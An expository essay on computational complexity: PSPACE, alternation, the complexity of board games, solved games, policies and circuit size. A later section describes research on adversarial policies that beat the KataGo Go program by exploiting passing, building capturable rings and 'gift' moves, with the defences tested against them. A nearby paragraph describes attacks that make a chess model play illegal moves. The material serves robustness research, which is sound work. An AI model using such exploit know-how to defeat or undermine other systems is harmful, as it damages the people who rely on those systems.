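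The game can even be set up so that the machine doesn't have to evaluate the clauses. In UMass notes on the same theorem, once all the variables have values, Black chooses a clause and White chooses a variable or negated variable in it. The machine then looks up only that variable. For example, if a = 1 and b = c = 0, Black might choose the third clause, and White would choose ¬c.

Deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is a complete problem for PSPACE. The walk shows that the problem is in PSPACE, and the midpoint game shows how to translate every other PSPACE problem into it. Let Ψᵢ(C, C′) say that the machine can get from configuration C to configuration C′ in at most 2ⁱ steps. For a single step, one can write such a formula by Cook's method for describing a machine's run. The obvious way to build the longer ones is

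Ψᵢ(C, C′) = ∃v (Ψᵢ₋₁(C, v) ∧ Ψᵢ₋₁(v, C′)),

where v is the midpoint. This fails, as Bun (2023), in *Savitch's Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness*, explains, because each formula contains two copies of the previous one, so after m rounds there are 2^m copies. Bun's remedy is to let a "for every" select the half:

Ψᵢ(C, C′) = ∃v ∀x ∀y [((x = C ∧ y = v) ∨ (x = v ∧ y = C′)) ⇒ Ψᵢ₋₁(x, y)].

Here each letter stands for a configuration of m bits. The formula contains only one copy of Ψᵢ₋₁, which must hold for both halves because x and y range over both. Each round adds a number of symbols roughly proportional to m, and the final formula's length is roughly proportional to m². Without universal quantifiers, the translated formula would have been exponentially long.

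Stockmeyer and Meyer proved this completeness result before anyone defined alternating machines, and it holds even for formulas whose clauses contain at most three variables. According to Fortnow, they did not realise at the time that they had found a new way to view memory.

The whole polynomial hierarchy lies in PSPACE, since the walk handles any fixed number of blocks. If the two were equal, deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true would be on some level k of the hierarchy. Every problem in the hierarchy would then reduce to it, and the hierarchy would collapse to level k. Theorists who believe that the hierarchy is infinite therefore believe that some PSPACE problems lie outside it. No one has proved either belief, and even P might equal PSPACE, which Bun notes would imply P = NP.

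### Why a claim and its flaw are equally hard

PSPACE is *closed under complement*, which means that if a problem is in PSPACE, so is the problem with yes and no exchanged. A procedure that solves the first problem in polynomial memory also solves the second if it reverses its answer at the end. This requires the procedure to always halt, but a counter of m bits can stop any run that reaches 2^m steps, since such a run must be in a loop.

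The same trick does not work for NP. O'Connor (2023), in *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, traces the difficulty to the rule that one accepting branch is enough. If a nondeterministic machine has some accepting and some rejecting branches, it accepts, and it still accepts after one reverses the answer on every branch. In an alternating machine one can also exchange the existential and universal states, and the reversal then works. For formulas, the corresponding rule is

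¬ ∃a ∀b ∃c F ⇔ ∀a ∃b ∀c ¬F.

At a fixed level of the hierarchy, this exchange gives a different class, such as Π₂ instead of Σ₂, and putting a dummy quantifier in front would add a block. A problem in PSPACE stays in PSPACE when a block is added.

A critic who says that the manager's d-day claim is false is therefore making the same general kind of claim. Any method that establishes PSPACE claims also establishes their flaws, after a short translation. The crashing program was different, because its flaw had a witness and the claim apparently did not. If every false quantified Boolean formula had a short witness of its falsity, or if every true one had a short witness of its truth, PSPACE would equal NP. So unless NP = PSPACE, some true claims and some flaws lack short witnesses. Assuming NP ≠ PSPACE is safer than the assumption for ∀∃ claims, because NP = PSPACE would imply NP = coNP, but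 the converse is not known to hold.

### Alternation with polynomial memory

Chandra and colleagues also considered alternating machines with a polynomial limit on memory and none on time. These solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME, which ordinary machines solve in time 2^p(n) for some polynomial p.

One direction again works by labelling configurations. An alternating machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations, so an ordinary machine with exponential time can write them all down. It labels the halting ones, then goes through the list repeatedly, labelling each configuration once its successors' labels determine its own. Every pass except the last adds at least one label, so the process ends in exponential time. Configurations that remain unlabelled do not lead to acceptance.

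In the other direction, the players argue about single tape squares. The midpoint game doesn't work here because a machine that runs for exponential time may fill an exponentially long tape, so White could not write down even one configuration. The run can be laid out as a table in which each row shows the tape at one moment, with the machine's state marked at the head's square. White claims that a certain square in the last row shows acceptance. To defend a claim about a square, White names the contents of the three squares above it (the same square one step earlier and its two neighbours), which must produce the claimed contents under the machine's rules. Black challenges one of the three. The dispute moves up one row each round until it reaches the first row, where the alternating machine can compare the claim with the input.

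If White's claim about a square is false, at least one of White's claims about the three squares above it must also be false, since the true contents would have produced the true result. Black can therefore dispute a false claim in every row up to the top. For a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the game can last 2¹⁰⁰ rounds, but the machine can discard everything the players said before and store only the current row, column and claimed symbol, which takes little more than 200 bits.

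*Alternation* summarises these results as a shift by one place. Alternation turns logarithmic memory into polynomial time, polynomial time into polynomial memory, and polynomial memory into exponential time. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) uses the last result to analyse neural networks that call themselves on subproblems. The existential and universal branches become calls and returns, and a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes each step.

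EXPTIME provably contains problems outside P, so no polynomial-time procedure can solve its complete problems. These include deciding who wins certain board games with no polynomial limit on the number of moves. Nobody has proved that NP differs from EXPTIME, so every yes-answer to these problems might still have a short witness that is hard to find.

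## Game positions and the checking of a claimed winning move

Many of the best-known complete problems for PSPACE and EXPTIME come from board games, generalized to boards of any size. In chess, a *position* is the arrangement of the pieces and whose turn it is. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) puts the number of chess positions between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰. A large enough table could list the correct result for each position, and looking one up would take a fixed time. Nobody could build that table, but complexity theory measures how work grows with the input, and an ordinary chessboard has a fixed size. Theorists therefore study chess on an n × n board, with one king on each side and any number of other pieces. The problem is to decide, given a position, whether the player to move can force a win.

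### How long a game can last

In Hex, Red and Blue take turns colouring the cells of a diamond-shaped board. Red tries to connect the top edge to the bottom with a path of red cells, and Blue tries to connect the left edge to the right. Even and Tarjan generalised the game to arbitrary networks, where the players claim junctions and one player tries to link two given junctions. In *A Combinatorial Problem Which Is Complete in Polynomial Space* (1976), they proved that deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete. Reisch proved the same for partly filled Hex boards in 1981.

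Every move in Hex fills a cell, so a game on an n × n board ends within n² moves. The tree walk from the previous section can therefore solve any position in polynomial memory, which places Hex in PSPACE. Othello, in which every move also fills a square, is PSPACE-complete too.

Chess pieces can return to earlier squares, so a game can last much longer. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) mentions a position on the ordinary board with only seven pieces in which mate takes 545 moves against the best defence. The number of positions on an n × n board is exponential, and so is the only obvious limit on the length of a forced win. An alternating machine can still play the game out in polynomial memory, since it needs to store only the current position. The problem is therefore in EXPTIME, by the theorem of Chandra and colleagues about such machines.

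Generalized chess is complete for EXPTIME. *The Complexity of Playing Durak* credits this result to Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981), and credits Robson with similar results for Go (1983) and checkers (1984). The Go result assumes the Japanese ko rule, which stops a player from immediately retaking a single stone but allows longer cycles of captures. Therefore, no polynomial-time procedure can solve these three games. For Hex, the same conclusion depends on the unproved belief that P differs from PSPACE.

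The chess result assumes no fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. An ordinary game has at most 30 captures and 96 pawn moves, so with the rule a forced win takes fewer than 6,400 moves. On an n × n board, the numbers of captures and pawn moves are polynomial in n. If the fifty-move limit is replaced by any polynomial in n, the whole game has polynomial length, and the problem is then in PSPACE.

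*Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (Shen and Wu, 2014) states that two-player games with a polynomial limit on moves tend to be PSPACE-complete, and those without one tend to be EXPTIME-complete. Some variants are harder still, such as those that forbid repeating any earlier position, because the players have to take the whole history of the game into account.

A game can have many possible moves and still be easy. Fraenkel's example is nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap and whoever takes the last counter wins. Moderately large games of nim offer more moves than chess, but perfect play only requires writing the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and leaving the opponent with an even number of 1s in every column. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the winning move reduces the 3 to 1, which leaves 001, 100 and 101. Counting the 1s in each column is enough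 to check this move, without examining any of the opponent's replies.

### From a formula to a game

To prove that a game is PSPACE-hard, one translates quantified formulas into positions. Slides from the University of Washington use the game Generalized Geography. The players take turns moving a token along arrows that join places on a map, always to a place it has not yet visited. A player who cannot move loses.

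For the formula from the previous section, ∃a ∀b ∃c (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c), each variable becomes a diamond of four places. Arrows lead from the top to a "true" side and a "false" side, from both sides to the bottom, and from there to the top of the next diamond. The token starts at the top of the diamond for a, with White to move. White chooses a side, Black must move to the bottom, and White must move to the top of the diamond for b, where Black chooses a side. The next two moves are again forced, so White chooses the side for c. Black must then move to the bottom, and White's only move leads out of the last diamond to a junction.

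From the junction, Black picks a clause and White picks a variable or negated variable in it, as before. The only arrow from White's choice leads back to the side of a diamond that would make that choice true. If the token has already been there, Black cannot move and White wins. Otherwise Black moves there, and White is stuck because the only arrow from there leads to the bottom of the diamond, which the token has already visited.

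In the earlier example, with a = 1 and b = c = 0, White answers the third clause with ¬c. The arrow leads to the "false" side of c, and White wins because the token has already visited it. If White had set c = 1, that side would still be unvisited and Black would win. In general, White can force a win exactly when the formula is true. A game of Geography cannot have more moves than the map has places, so the problem is also in PSPACE, and hence PSPACE-complete. In a proof for a real board game, most of the work is building the diamonds and junctions out of legal arrangements of pieces.

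### Is this move a win?

A move wins if it leaves the opponent in a lost position. In these games, checking a claim that a particular move wins is no easier than finding a winning move, whereas a rota is easier to check than to find.

Anyone who can solve positions can check a claimed winning move by making it and solving the resulting position. The reverse also works in Hex, where the player to move can force a win exactly when at least one legal move is winning, so checking every move solves the position. An n × n board has at most n² legal moves, so the two tasks differ in difficulty by at most a polynomial factor.

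In Geography, checking one claimed winning move is enough to decide whether the player to move loses from a place s. Suppose we add a new place whose only arrow leads to s and put the token there. The claim "moving to s wins" is then true exactly when the next player loses from s. Deciding whether the player to move wins is PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE is closed under complement, so checking a claimed winning move is also PSPACE-complete.

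The argument for Hex works only if there are few enough moves to check one by one. In Phutball, John Conway's version of football on a Go board, one move can consist of many jumps. Demaine, Demaine and Eppstein (2002) proved in *Phutball Endgames are Hard* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a player can win immediately. A claimed immediate win is still easy to check by following the jumps. In checkers, even finding an immediate win takes only polynomial time.

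Suppose a player claims that a Hex move wins for Red, and a critic offers a reply by Blue as a refutation. The reply refutes the claim only if Blue wins after it, so the critic has made the same kind of claim as the player, one move later. If Red replies, the critic must show that Blue still wins from the new position, and so on until the board is nearly full. Beating the player in a game doesn't refute the claim either, because the player may have made a mistake after the claimed move (people have beaten strong Go programs by exploiting such mistakes).

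If every false claim that a move wins had a short witness of its falsity, NP would equal PSPACE. In Geography, the claim "moving to s wins" is false exactly when the player to move at s can force a win. Any quantified formula can be translated into a position s where that player can force a win exactly when the formula is true, so a short witness against the move would also be a short proof of the formula.

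A claimed mate in two is correct if, after White's first move, White can answer every reply by Black with mate. If each side has about thirty moves available, a checker need only try about 900 combinations of Black's reply and White's second move. If the claim is false, a critic can name one reply that refutes it, and the checker can confirm that none of White's thirty or so moves then gives mate.

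The same approach works on an n × n board. There are at most n² pieces, each with at most about 4n moves, so the number of move combinations is polynomial. The claim has the form ∀∃, but each quantifier ranges over a list short enough to check in full, which puts the problem in P. For mate in k moves, the number is still polynomial if k is fixed. If k can grow with the board, the exponent grows too, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

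### The size of a proof

One can always prove that a winning move wins by writing out a reply to everything the opponent might do. If a game lasts d moves and each position offers b choices, there are b^d possible games. The proof includes only one move at each of the winner's turns but all b moves at each of the loser's, so it has about b^(d/2) final positions. With three choices and four moves, that is 9 final positions instead of 81. Proving a draw takes two such proofs, one showing that the first player can avoid losing and one showing that the second player can.

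Halving the exponent makes the proof much shorter, but its length is still exponential. If chess games lasted 100 moves, counting each side's moves separately, with 30 choices at each move, a proof would have about 10⁷⁴ leaves. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in game-playing programs, skips lines of play that cannot change the result. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that it examines about b^(d/2) positions in the best case, when it tries the best moves first.

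Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, and a program that remembers positions can avoid solving them twice. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) estimates that Othello has about ten moves per position and 58 moves per game. The formula gives 10²⁹ leaves, but there are only about 10²⁸ possible positions, so many of the leaves must be repeats.

### Solved games

A game is *ultra-weakly* solved if researchers know who wins from the starting position, *weakly* solved if they also have a strategy that achieves this result, and *strongly* solved if they can give the result for every position. Only a strong solution lets someone check a claimed winning move in every position.

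Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers by proving that it is a draw. They began in 1989 and at one point used more than 200 processors. Working backwards from the end of the game, they computed the result of every position with at most ten pieces, about 39 trillion positions, and compressed the results to 237 gigabytes. A second program searched forwards from the opening until it reached these positions. This took about 10¹⁴ steps, far fewer than the game's 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The full proof tree would have filled many tens of terabytes, so they stored only the top of it, about ten million positions. A sceptic who wants to follow a line of play beyond the stored part has to repeat a search that takes about two minutes.

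Takizawa's proof that Othello is a draw took much more work. Takizawa first evaluated 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, then selected 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would prove the draw. Confirming them required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in total. The program examined about 12 million positions per second for each gigahertz of a processor core, so repeating the search on one three-gigahertz core would take about 1,300 years.

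Much of this effort went into positions where one side seemed to be far ahead. A good player would avoid most of them, but the proof has to cover every move the opponent could make, including bad ones. Takizawa found no estimated lead large enough to make skipping the search safe. The program never loses from the starting position, but it may fail to win after an opponent's blunder, because proving a draw only requires showing that each side can avoid losing.

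Connect Four is small enough for a strong solution on ordinary hardware. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes an 89.6-gigabyte table covering every position, which took 47 hours to compute. A search using this table confirms in 9.2 seconds that the first player wins by starting in the centre.

Only endgames of chess have been strongly solved. Programs solve them by *retrograde analysis*, which starts from checkmates and works backwards, much as the EXPTIME algorithm in the previous section labels configurations. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, and one set takes up about 140 terabytes. The chess website Lichess has announced a partial set for eight pieces, *Op1*, which covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote unless there is a capture, and any capture leads to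 a seven-piece position whose result is known, so there is no need to solve the many other eight-piece endgames that promotions could produce. The set takes up 63 tebibytes and contains 5 × 10¹⁴ positions. These are about 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but account for roughly half of the eight-piece endgames that occur in practice.

One of these positions comes from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish convincingly that only bishop to h1 would have drawn for Black, and the new table confirms this at once.

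Such a table can serve as a proof, though a very long one. The Lichess table records how many moves each win needs to reach mate or a winning capture or promotion. A checker can verify entry by entry that every winning position has a move that brings the win closer, and that every move from a losing position leaves the opponent winning. The distances matter because a table that recorded only wins, draws and losses could pass this test even if the supposed winner kept repeating positions and never won.

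The programmer who posts as syzygy has written software that could in principle compute all 2,520 eight-piece tables, but does not expect a complete set before the end of 2030. In the forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026), syzygy estimates that the full set would occupy 1.5 to 2 petabytes. A table for four knights against two rooks took under six hours to compute, but it is about 48 times smaller than some others because its pieces repeat.

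### Knowing who wins without knowing how

The first player can force a win in Hex from an empty board. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) credits the short proof to John Nash. A full Hex board always has exactly one winner, so one player must have a winning strategy. Suppose it were the second player. The first player could colour any cell and then follow that strategy as if moving second. If the strategy called for a cell the first player already held, they could colour any other free cell instead, since an extra cell never hurts in Hex. Both players could then force a win, which is impossible, so the winning strategy must belong to the first player.

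In Hex on an n × n board, the claim that the first player wins has about n² alternating quantifiers, but a *strategy-stealing* argument proves it for every board size in a few lines, without giving a winning first move. Schaeffer and colleagues use Hex as their example of an ultra-weakly solved game because no one knew a winning strategy for large boards.

Bodwin and Grossman proved that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard for a class of games in which one always exists. In these games, players take turns claiming elements of a set, and the first to complete a winning combination wins. Both players have the same winning combinations and draws are impossible, so strategy stealing guarantees that the first player can win.

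The proof starts from any partly filled Hex position Q with Red to move. The new game contains two copies of Q and two extra elements, r and b. A player wins by holding

- r and a winning path for Red in at least one copy,
- b and winning paths for Blue in both copies, or
- both r and b.

If the first player takes b, the second player must take r at once. The first player then needs to win both copies of Q as Blue. If Blue can win Q when Red moves first, the first player can win both by answering each move in the copy where it was made. Then b is also the only winning first move, because otherwise the second player could take b and win in the same way. But if Red can win Q by moving first, taking b fails. After the second player takes r, the first player can move in only one of the copies, and the second player moves first in the other and wins there as Red.

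Therefore, if a winning first move in the new game is b, Blue wins Q, and if it is any other move, Red wins Q. Although a winning move is known to exist, finding it is as hard as solving Q. Bodwin and Grossman add that there is, in general, no short certificate that a proposed first move wins.

Bodwin and Grossman's theorem does not settle how hard it is to find a winning first move on an empty Hex board. There is only one empty board of each size, so the usual method of encoding many different formulas as starting positions does not apply. Reisch's hard positions are partly filled, and Bodwin and Grossman point out that a skilled player might win from the empty board without meeting one of them.

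## Claims about a fixed policy and claims about a position

A critic of a ∀∃ claim has to rule out every response, and a manager can remove that burden by naming the responses in advance. Suppose the manager again submits a program π that produces a rota for any ten absences, and claims that its rotas always work. A fixed rule of this kind, with a response to every situation, is a *policy*. The claim "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)" becomes

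for every x, R(x, π(x)),

which has only one quantifier. If π runs in polynomial time, this is a coNP claim, like the one about the crashing program. Ten names for which π prints a faulty rota are a witness, although the critic may have to search for a long time to find them.

The same substitution works for quantified formulas. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) explains that a policy for the ∃ variables wins exactly when substituting it leaves a formula that is true for all values of the ∀ variables. In the earlier example, ∃a ∀b ∃c (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c), White's policy "a = 1, c = b" gives (1 ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ b) ∧ (0 ∨ b ∨ ¬b), which is true for both values of b. The policy "a = 1, c = 1" reduces the formula to b, which b = 0 makes false.

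Black can commit to a policy too. According to *Reintroducing the Second Player in EPR* (2026), a formula is false exactly when some policy for the ∀ variables makes it false whatever White does. A critic who claims to have such a policy runs the same risk as the manager, because one line of play in which White satisfies the formula refutes the claim.

### One lost game

The manager's claim about d days of absences had 2d quantifier blocks. If a fixed policy draws up each rota from the absences so far, the claim becomes "for every sequence of d sets of absences, the policy copes", which has a single block. To refute it, the critic sends d sets of names, and the checker runs the policy day by day until it fails. Fixing the policy in advance moves the claim from PSPACE to coNP.

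To show that a policy for Red can lose at Hex, a critic only needs to list Blue's moves in one game that Blue wins. The checker computes Red's replies and looks at the final board. This list is a witness because the policy is deterministic and fast and the game is short. In generalized chess without a fifty-move rule, the quickest win against a policy may take exponentially many moves, so the list may be too long to send. If the policy looks only at the current position, deciding whether any line of play beats it is still in PSPACE, because a machine can guess the opponent's moves one at a time and remember only the latest position, and guessing does not enlarge PSPACE. Deciding whether a player can force a win from a position, with no policy fixed, is EXPTIME-complete.

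*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies the idea to a model that generates chess moves, where a reply only has to be legal to be adequate. In one of its attacks, the attacker always plays the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. In another, a second program reads the board position from the model's internal state, and the attacker chooses moves that make this reading as wrong as possible. If the model then makes an illegal move, anyone who knows the rules can confirm it from the list of moves.

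### What a bad input leaves open

If the manager's program fails for ten particular nurses, a better program may still find another rota that covers the shifts. The critic has refuted the program, but the original claim may still be true, just as the formula above is true even though "a = 1, c = 1" fails. However, a policy that works for every x does prove the ∀∃ claim.

The test of adequacy may also contain a quantifier. Suppose the manager promises that the program always uses as few agency nurses as possible. Ten names alone no longer refute this, because the critic must also show that a rota with fewer agency nurses exists. But the promise still has a single block of quantifiers, "for every x and every rota y′, y′ uses no fewer agency nurses than π(x)", so the names and the better rota together are a witness. A similar case arises in Boolean functional synthesis, the task of constructing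 a policy automatically from a formula. Akshay, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *What's hard about Boolean Functional Synthesis?*, require the policy to give a correct response whenever one exists, so a critic must present an input together with a correct response that the policy missed.

A claim is harder to refute when it contains a hidden "there is." If the manager promises that today's rota always leaves some workable rota for tomorrow, the critic must show that all of tomorrow's rotas fail, so the flaw again has the form ∃∀. The claim that a Hex program always plays a winning move when there is one is even harder to refute, because checking whether a single move wins is about as hard as solving the position. A program that loses from a winning position must have made a mistake, but the transcript does not show which move it was.

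If a policy chooses its moves at random, one lost game proves only that it can lose, perhaps once in a billion games. If the programmer lets the critic choose the random bits, they become part of the input, and a transcript that includes them is a witness. Otherwise, one has to estimate the policy's failure rate from many games.

### Short policies cannot always exist

If every true ∀∃ claim came with a usable policy, managers could always make claims that one example would refute if they were false. A policy always exists as a table with an entry for each x, but the table is usually exponentially long. The question is whether a short policy always exists, and "short" can be defined precisely using *Boolean circuits*. A circuit is a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates without loops, and its size is the number of gates.

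Suppose every true ∀∃ claim had a policy in the form of a circuit of polynomial size. Then, with C ranging over circuits up to that size,

∀x ∃y R(x, y) ⇔ ∃C ∀x R(x, C(x)).

If the left side is true, C exists by assumption. If the left side is false, some x has no adequate response, so every circuit fails on that x. The right side is a Σ₂ statement, so Π₂ would lie in Σ₂ and the hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

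Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and Luu (2023), in *A Critique of Sopin's "PH = PSPACE"*, proved the corresponding result for any number of alternations. They were examining a paper by Valerii Sopin that claimed to place all of PSPACE on the fourth level of the hierarchy by replacing the ∃ variables with functions. One difficulty they raised is that a function of n variables, written out as a table, has 2ⁿ entries. If short descriptions always existed, the consequence would be even more drastic than Sopin's claim:

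1. A quantified formula is true exactly when White has a winning policy, which consists of one function for each of White's variables. Each function depends only on Black's earlier choices.
2. By assumption, if White has a winning policy, there is one made of circuits of polynomial size.
3. The formula is therefore true exactly when *there are* circuits of that size such that, *for every* sequence of choices by Black, the resulting assignment satisfies the formula. A checker can run the circuits on one sequence in polynomial time.
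4. This is a Σ₂ statement. Since deciding such formulas is complete for PSPACE, PSPACE equals Σ₂.

The argument also works for Hex. If every won position had a winning policy of polynomial circuit size, a position would be won exactly when some circuit of that size beats every line of play, so PSPACE would equal Σ₂. It would even equal S₂, the class with two lawyers and a judge. Negating a false formula gives a true one with the players exchanged, so whichever player wins would have a short policy. Each lawyer could submit a circuit, and the judge would play the two against each other.

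Particular games can still have short winning policies. In nim, a player can win from every won position by following a few lines of instructions. But the argument shows that, unless PSPACE equals Σ₂, there is no polynomial bound on the length of the shortest winning policies for all won positions in a game like Hex.

### The Karp–Lipton theorem

In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton asked whether satisfiability might have polynomial-size circuits even if P differs from NP. P/poly is the class of problems with such circuits. It allows a different circuit for each input length, and nobody has to know how to construct them. By the Karp–Lipton theorem, if NP lies in P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. The University of Washington's *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* notes that Karp and Lipton credited Michael Sipser with sharpening the result.

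The proof in *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) first turns circuits that answer yes or no into circuits that find solutions. Given a formula φ(u, v) and a value for u, the new circuit checks whether some solution v has 0 as its first bit. If so, it keeps the 0, and otherwise it tries 1. It then finds each later bit the same way, keeping the bits already chosen. If v has m bits, about m copies of the yes-or-no circuit are enough. The result is a short policy for the claim "for every u there is a v such that φ(u, v)", and the equivalence above gives the collapse. Nobody has to trust the circuit, because the checker substitutes the circuit's answer into φ. Sengupta's observation about S₂ is a stronger version of this argument.

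Small policies also yield small circuits for NP. Akshay and colleagues show this with the problem of finding k mutual friends in a network. Here x describes the network and the number k, y is a list of people, and R checks the list. If a small circuit finds such a group whenever one exists, adding R to its output gives a small circuit that decides whether one exists. The problem is NP-complete, so every NP problem would have small circuits. Akshay, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) state the full equivalence in *Presburger Functional Synthesis*: every Boolean formula has a policy of polynomial size, in the sense of functional synthesis, if and only if NP lies in P/poly.

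The 2018 paper also argued that some policies must have exponential size, but this relied on a version of ETH that allows a different algorithm for each input length. The refutation of ETH also refuted that version, since one fast algorithm works for all lengths. The weaker conclusion, that some policies must be larger than any polynomial, still holds if Σ₂ differs from Π₂.

The 2025 paper proves an exponential lower bound on circuit size for claims about whole numbers of any size, without unproved assumptions. The conditions in these claims use only addition, comparison and remainders. In the hard cases, the inputs that have an adequate response form a pattern with a doubly exponential period, and a circuit needs exponentially many division gates to match it. The proof does not transfer to Boolean formulas, where a similar bound would show that NP is not contained in P/poly and hence that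 P differs from NP.

Many practical specifications have short policies. In its first phase, the 2018 algorithm uses a satisfiability solver to help build a policy of polynomial size and then to check it. This phase was enough for a large majority of the public benchmarks. It handles some outputs immediately. If changing an output from 0 to 1 never turns an adequate response into an inadequate one, the policy can always set that output to 1.

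### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search improves on this by looking ahead. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players.

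Researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could only play legal moves, but it could run KataGo's network on any position. Its search used that network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary program's search models the opponent as similar to itself. The adversary started from random weights, trained against early versions of KataGo first, and learned only from its own moves so that it would not imitate KataGo.

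The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It secured one corner and left a few stones inside KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo passed too early, and the territory with the stray stones did not count under the computer rules in use. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

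A new adversary, trained against the patched program, won differently, by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Training the adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

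*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three broader defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of training games from positions where a ring attack is under way. The second was nine rounds in which a defender and an adversary took turns training against each other. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because the developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge groups of stones by a local rule that fails on large rings. The table shows the results of new attacks on each version.

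| Defence | Successful attack | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ring | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | Wang and colleagues |
| No early passing | ring | 95.7% at 4,096 visits | Wang and colleagues |
| Ring positions, May 2023 | retrained ring | 47% at 4,096 visits | Wang and colleagues |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | retrained ring | 65% at 4,096 visits | Tseng and colleagues |
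| Ring positions, December 2023 | "gift" | 91% at 512 visits | Tseng and colleagues |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | retrained ring | 56% at 65,536 visits | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds | final adversary | 42% at 65,536 visits | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds | separately trained ring | 81% at 512 visits | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring | 78% at 65,536 visits | Tseng and colleagues |

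In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of games when the defender had 4,096 visits. The December 2023 network also held out better with more search. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the ring attack a 27% win rate against it at 65,536 visits. The attacks are also less varied than one might expect from their number. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the attacks on the nine-round defender and the transformer still captured rings.

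Every defence worked well against the attack it was trained on. The adversary from 2022 won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network with only 32 visits, and the nine-round defender usually beat all the earlier adversaries. But retraining produces a new policy, and a game the old network lost is no evidence against the new one until someone replays it. A critic therefore has to search again after each repair. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less computing because it needs no training. It looks for a varied set of situations where a given policy fails. Whether anyone can train a robust network is a different question, because it adds "there is a policy" to the front of the claim.

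Wang and colleagues wrote that KataGo "must have weak spots" because optimal play in Go is intractable. The collapse argument only weakly supports this, since it concerns boards of growing size and an ordinary board has a fixed 361 points. The games KataGo lost are better evidence. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* has downloadable records of them, and anyone with the same version of KataGo can test whether it plays the recorded moves. The test is quick without search, but at ten million visits per move, replaying a 350-move game would take about a week. A search that runs in many parallel threads also may not choose the same moves each time.

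These records refute the claim that KataGo's policy always wins, but they don't show whether Black or White wins from the empty board. Under the rules in use, games always end and the half-point in the scoring prevents draws, so one colour has a winning policy. The adversary beat KataGo with both colours, so KataGo lost some games with the colour that should win and must have made a mistake in each of them. Proving that Black wins would require a policy for Black that beats every reply by White. The adversary's policy is far from that, since even amateurs beat it.

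## Claims that a formula, circuit or explanation is the smallest

A policy that never fails may still be longer than necessary. Chip designers have the same concern about logic circuits, because unnecessary gates take up space and power. They would like to know that no smaller circuit does the same job. This claim covers every smaller circuit, including ones nobody has thought of. A question of this kind, about minimal formulas, led Meyer and Stockmeyer to the polynomial hierarchy.

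The usual version of the problem comes with a number k. Let the size of a formula be the number of times variables occur in it, so that (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b) has size 4. Given a formula φ and a number k, the problem is to decide whether

there is a formula ψ of size at most k such that, for every assignment v, φ(v) = ψ(v).

A formula φ has an equivalent of size at most k if some formula of size at most k agrees with φ on every input. This is an ∃∀ statement, so deciding whether it holds is a problem in Σ₂. To refute the claim that φ has no such equivalent, a critic needs to find one.

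For the formula of size 4, a critic might propose either "a" or "b" as a smaller equivalent.

| a | b | (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b) | Candidate "a" | Candidate "b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

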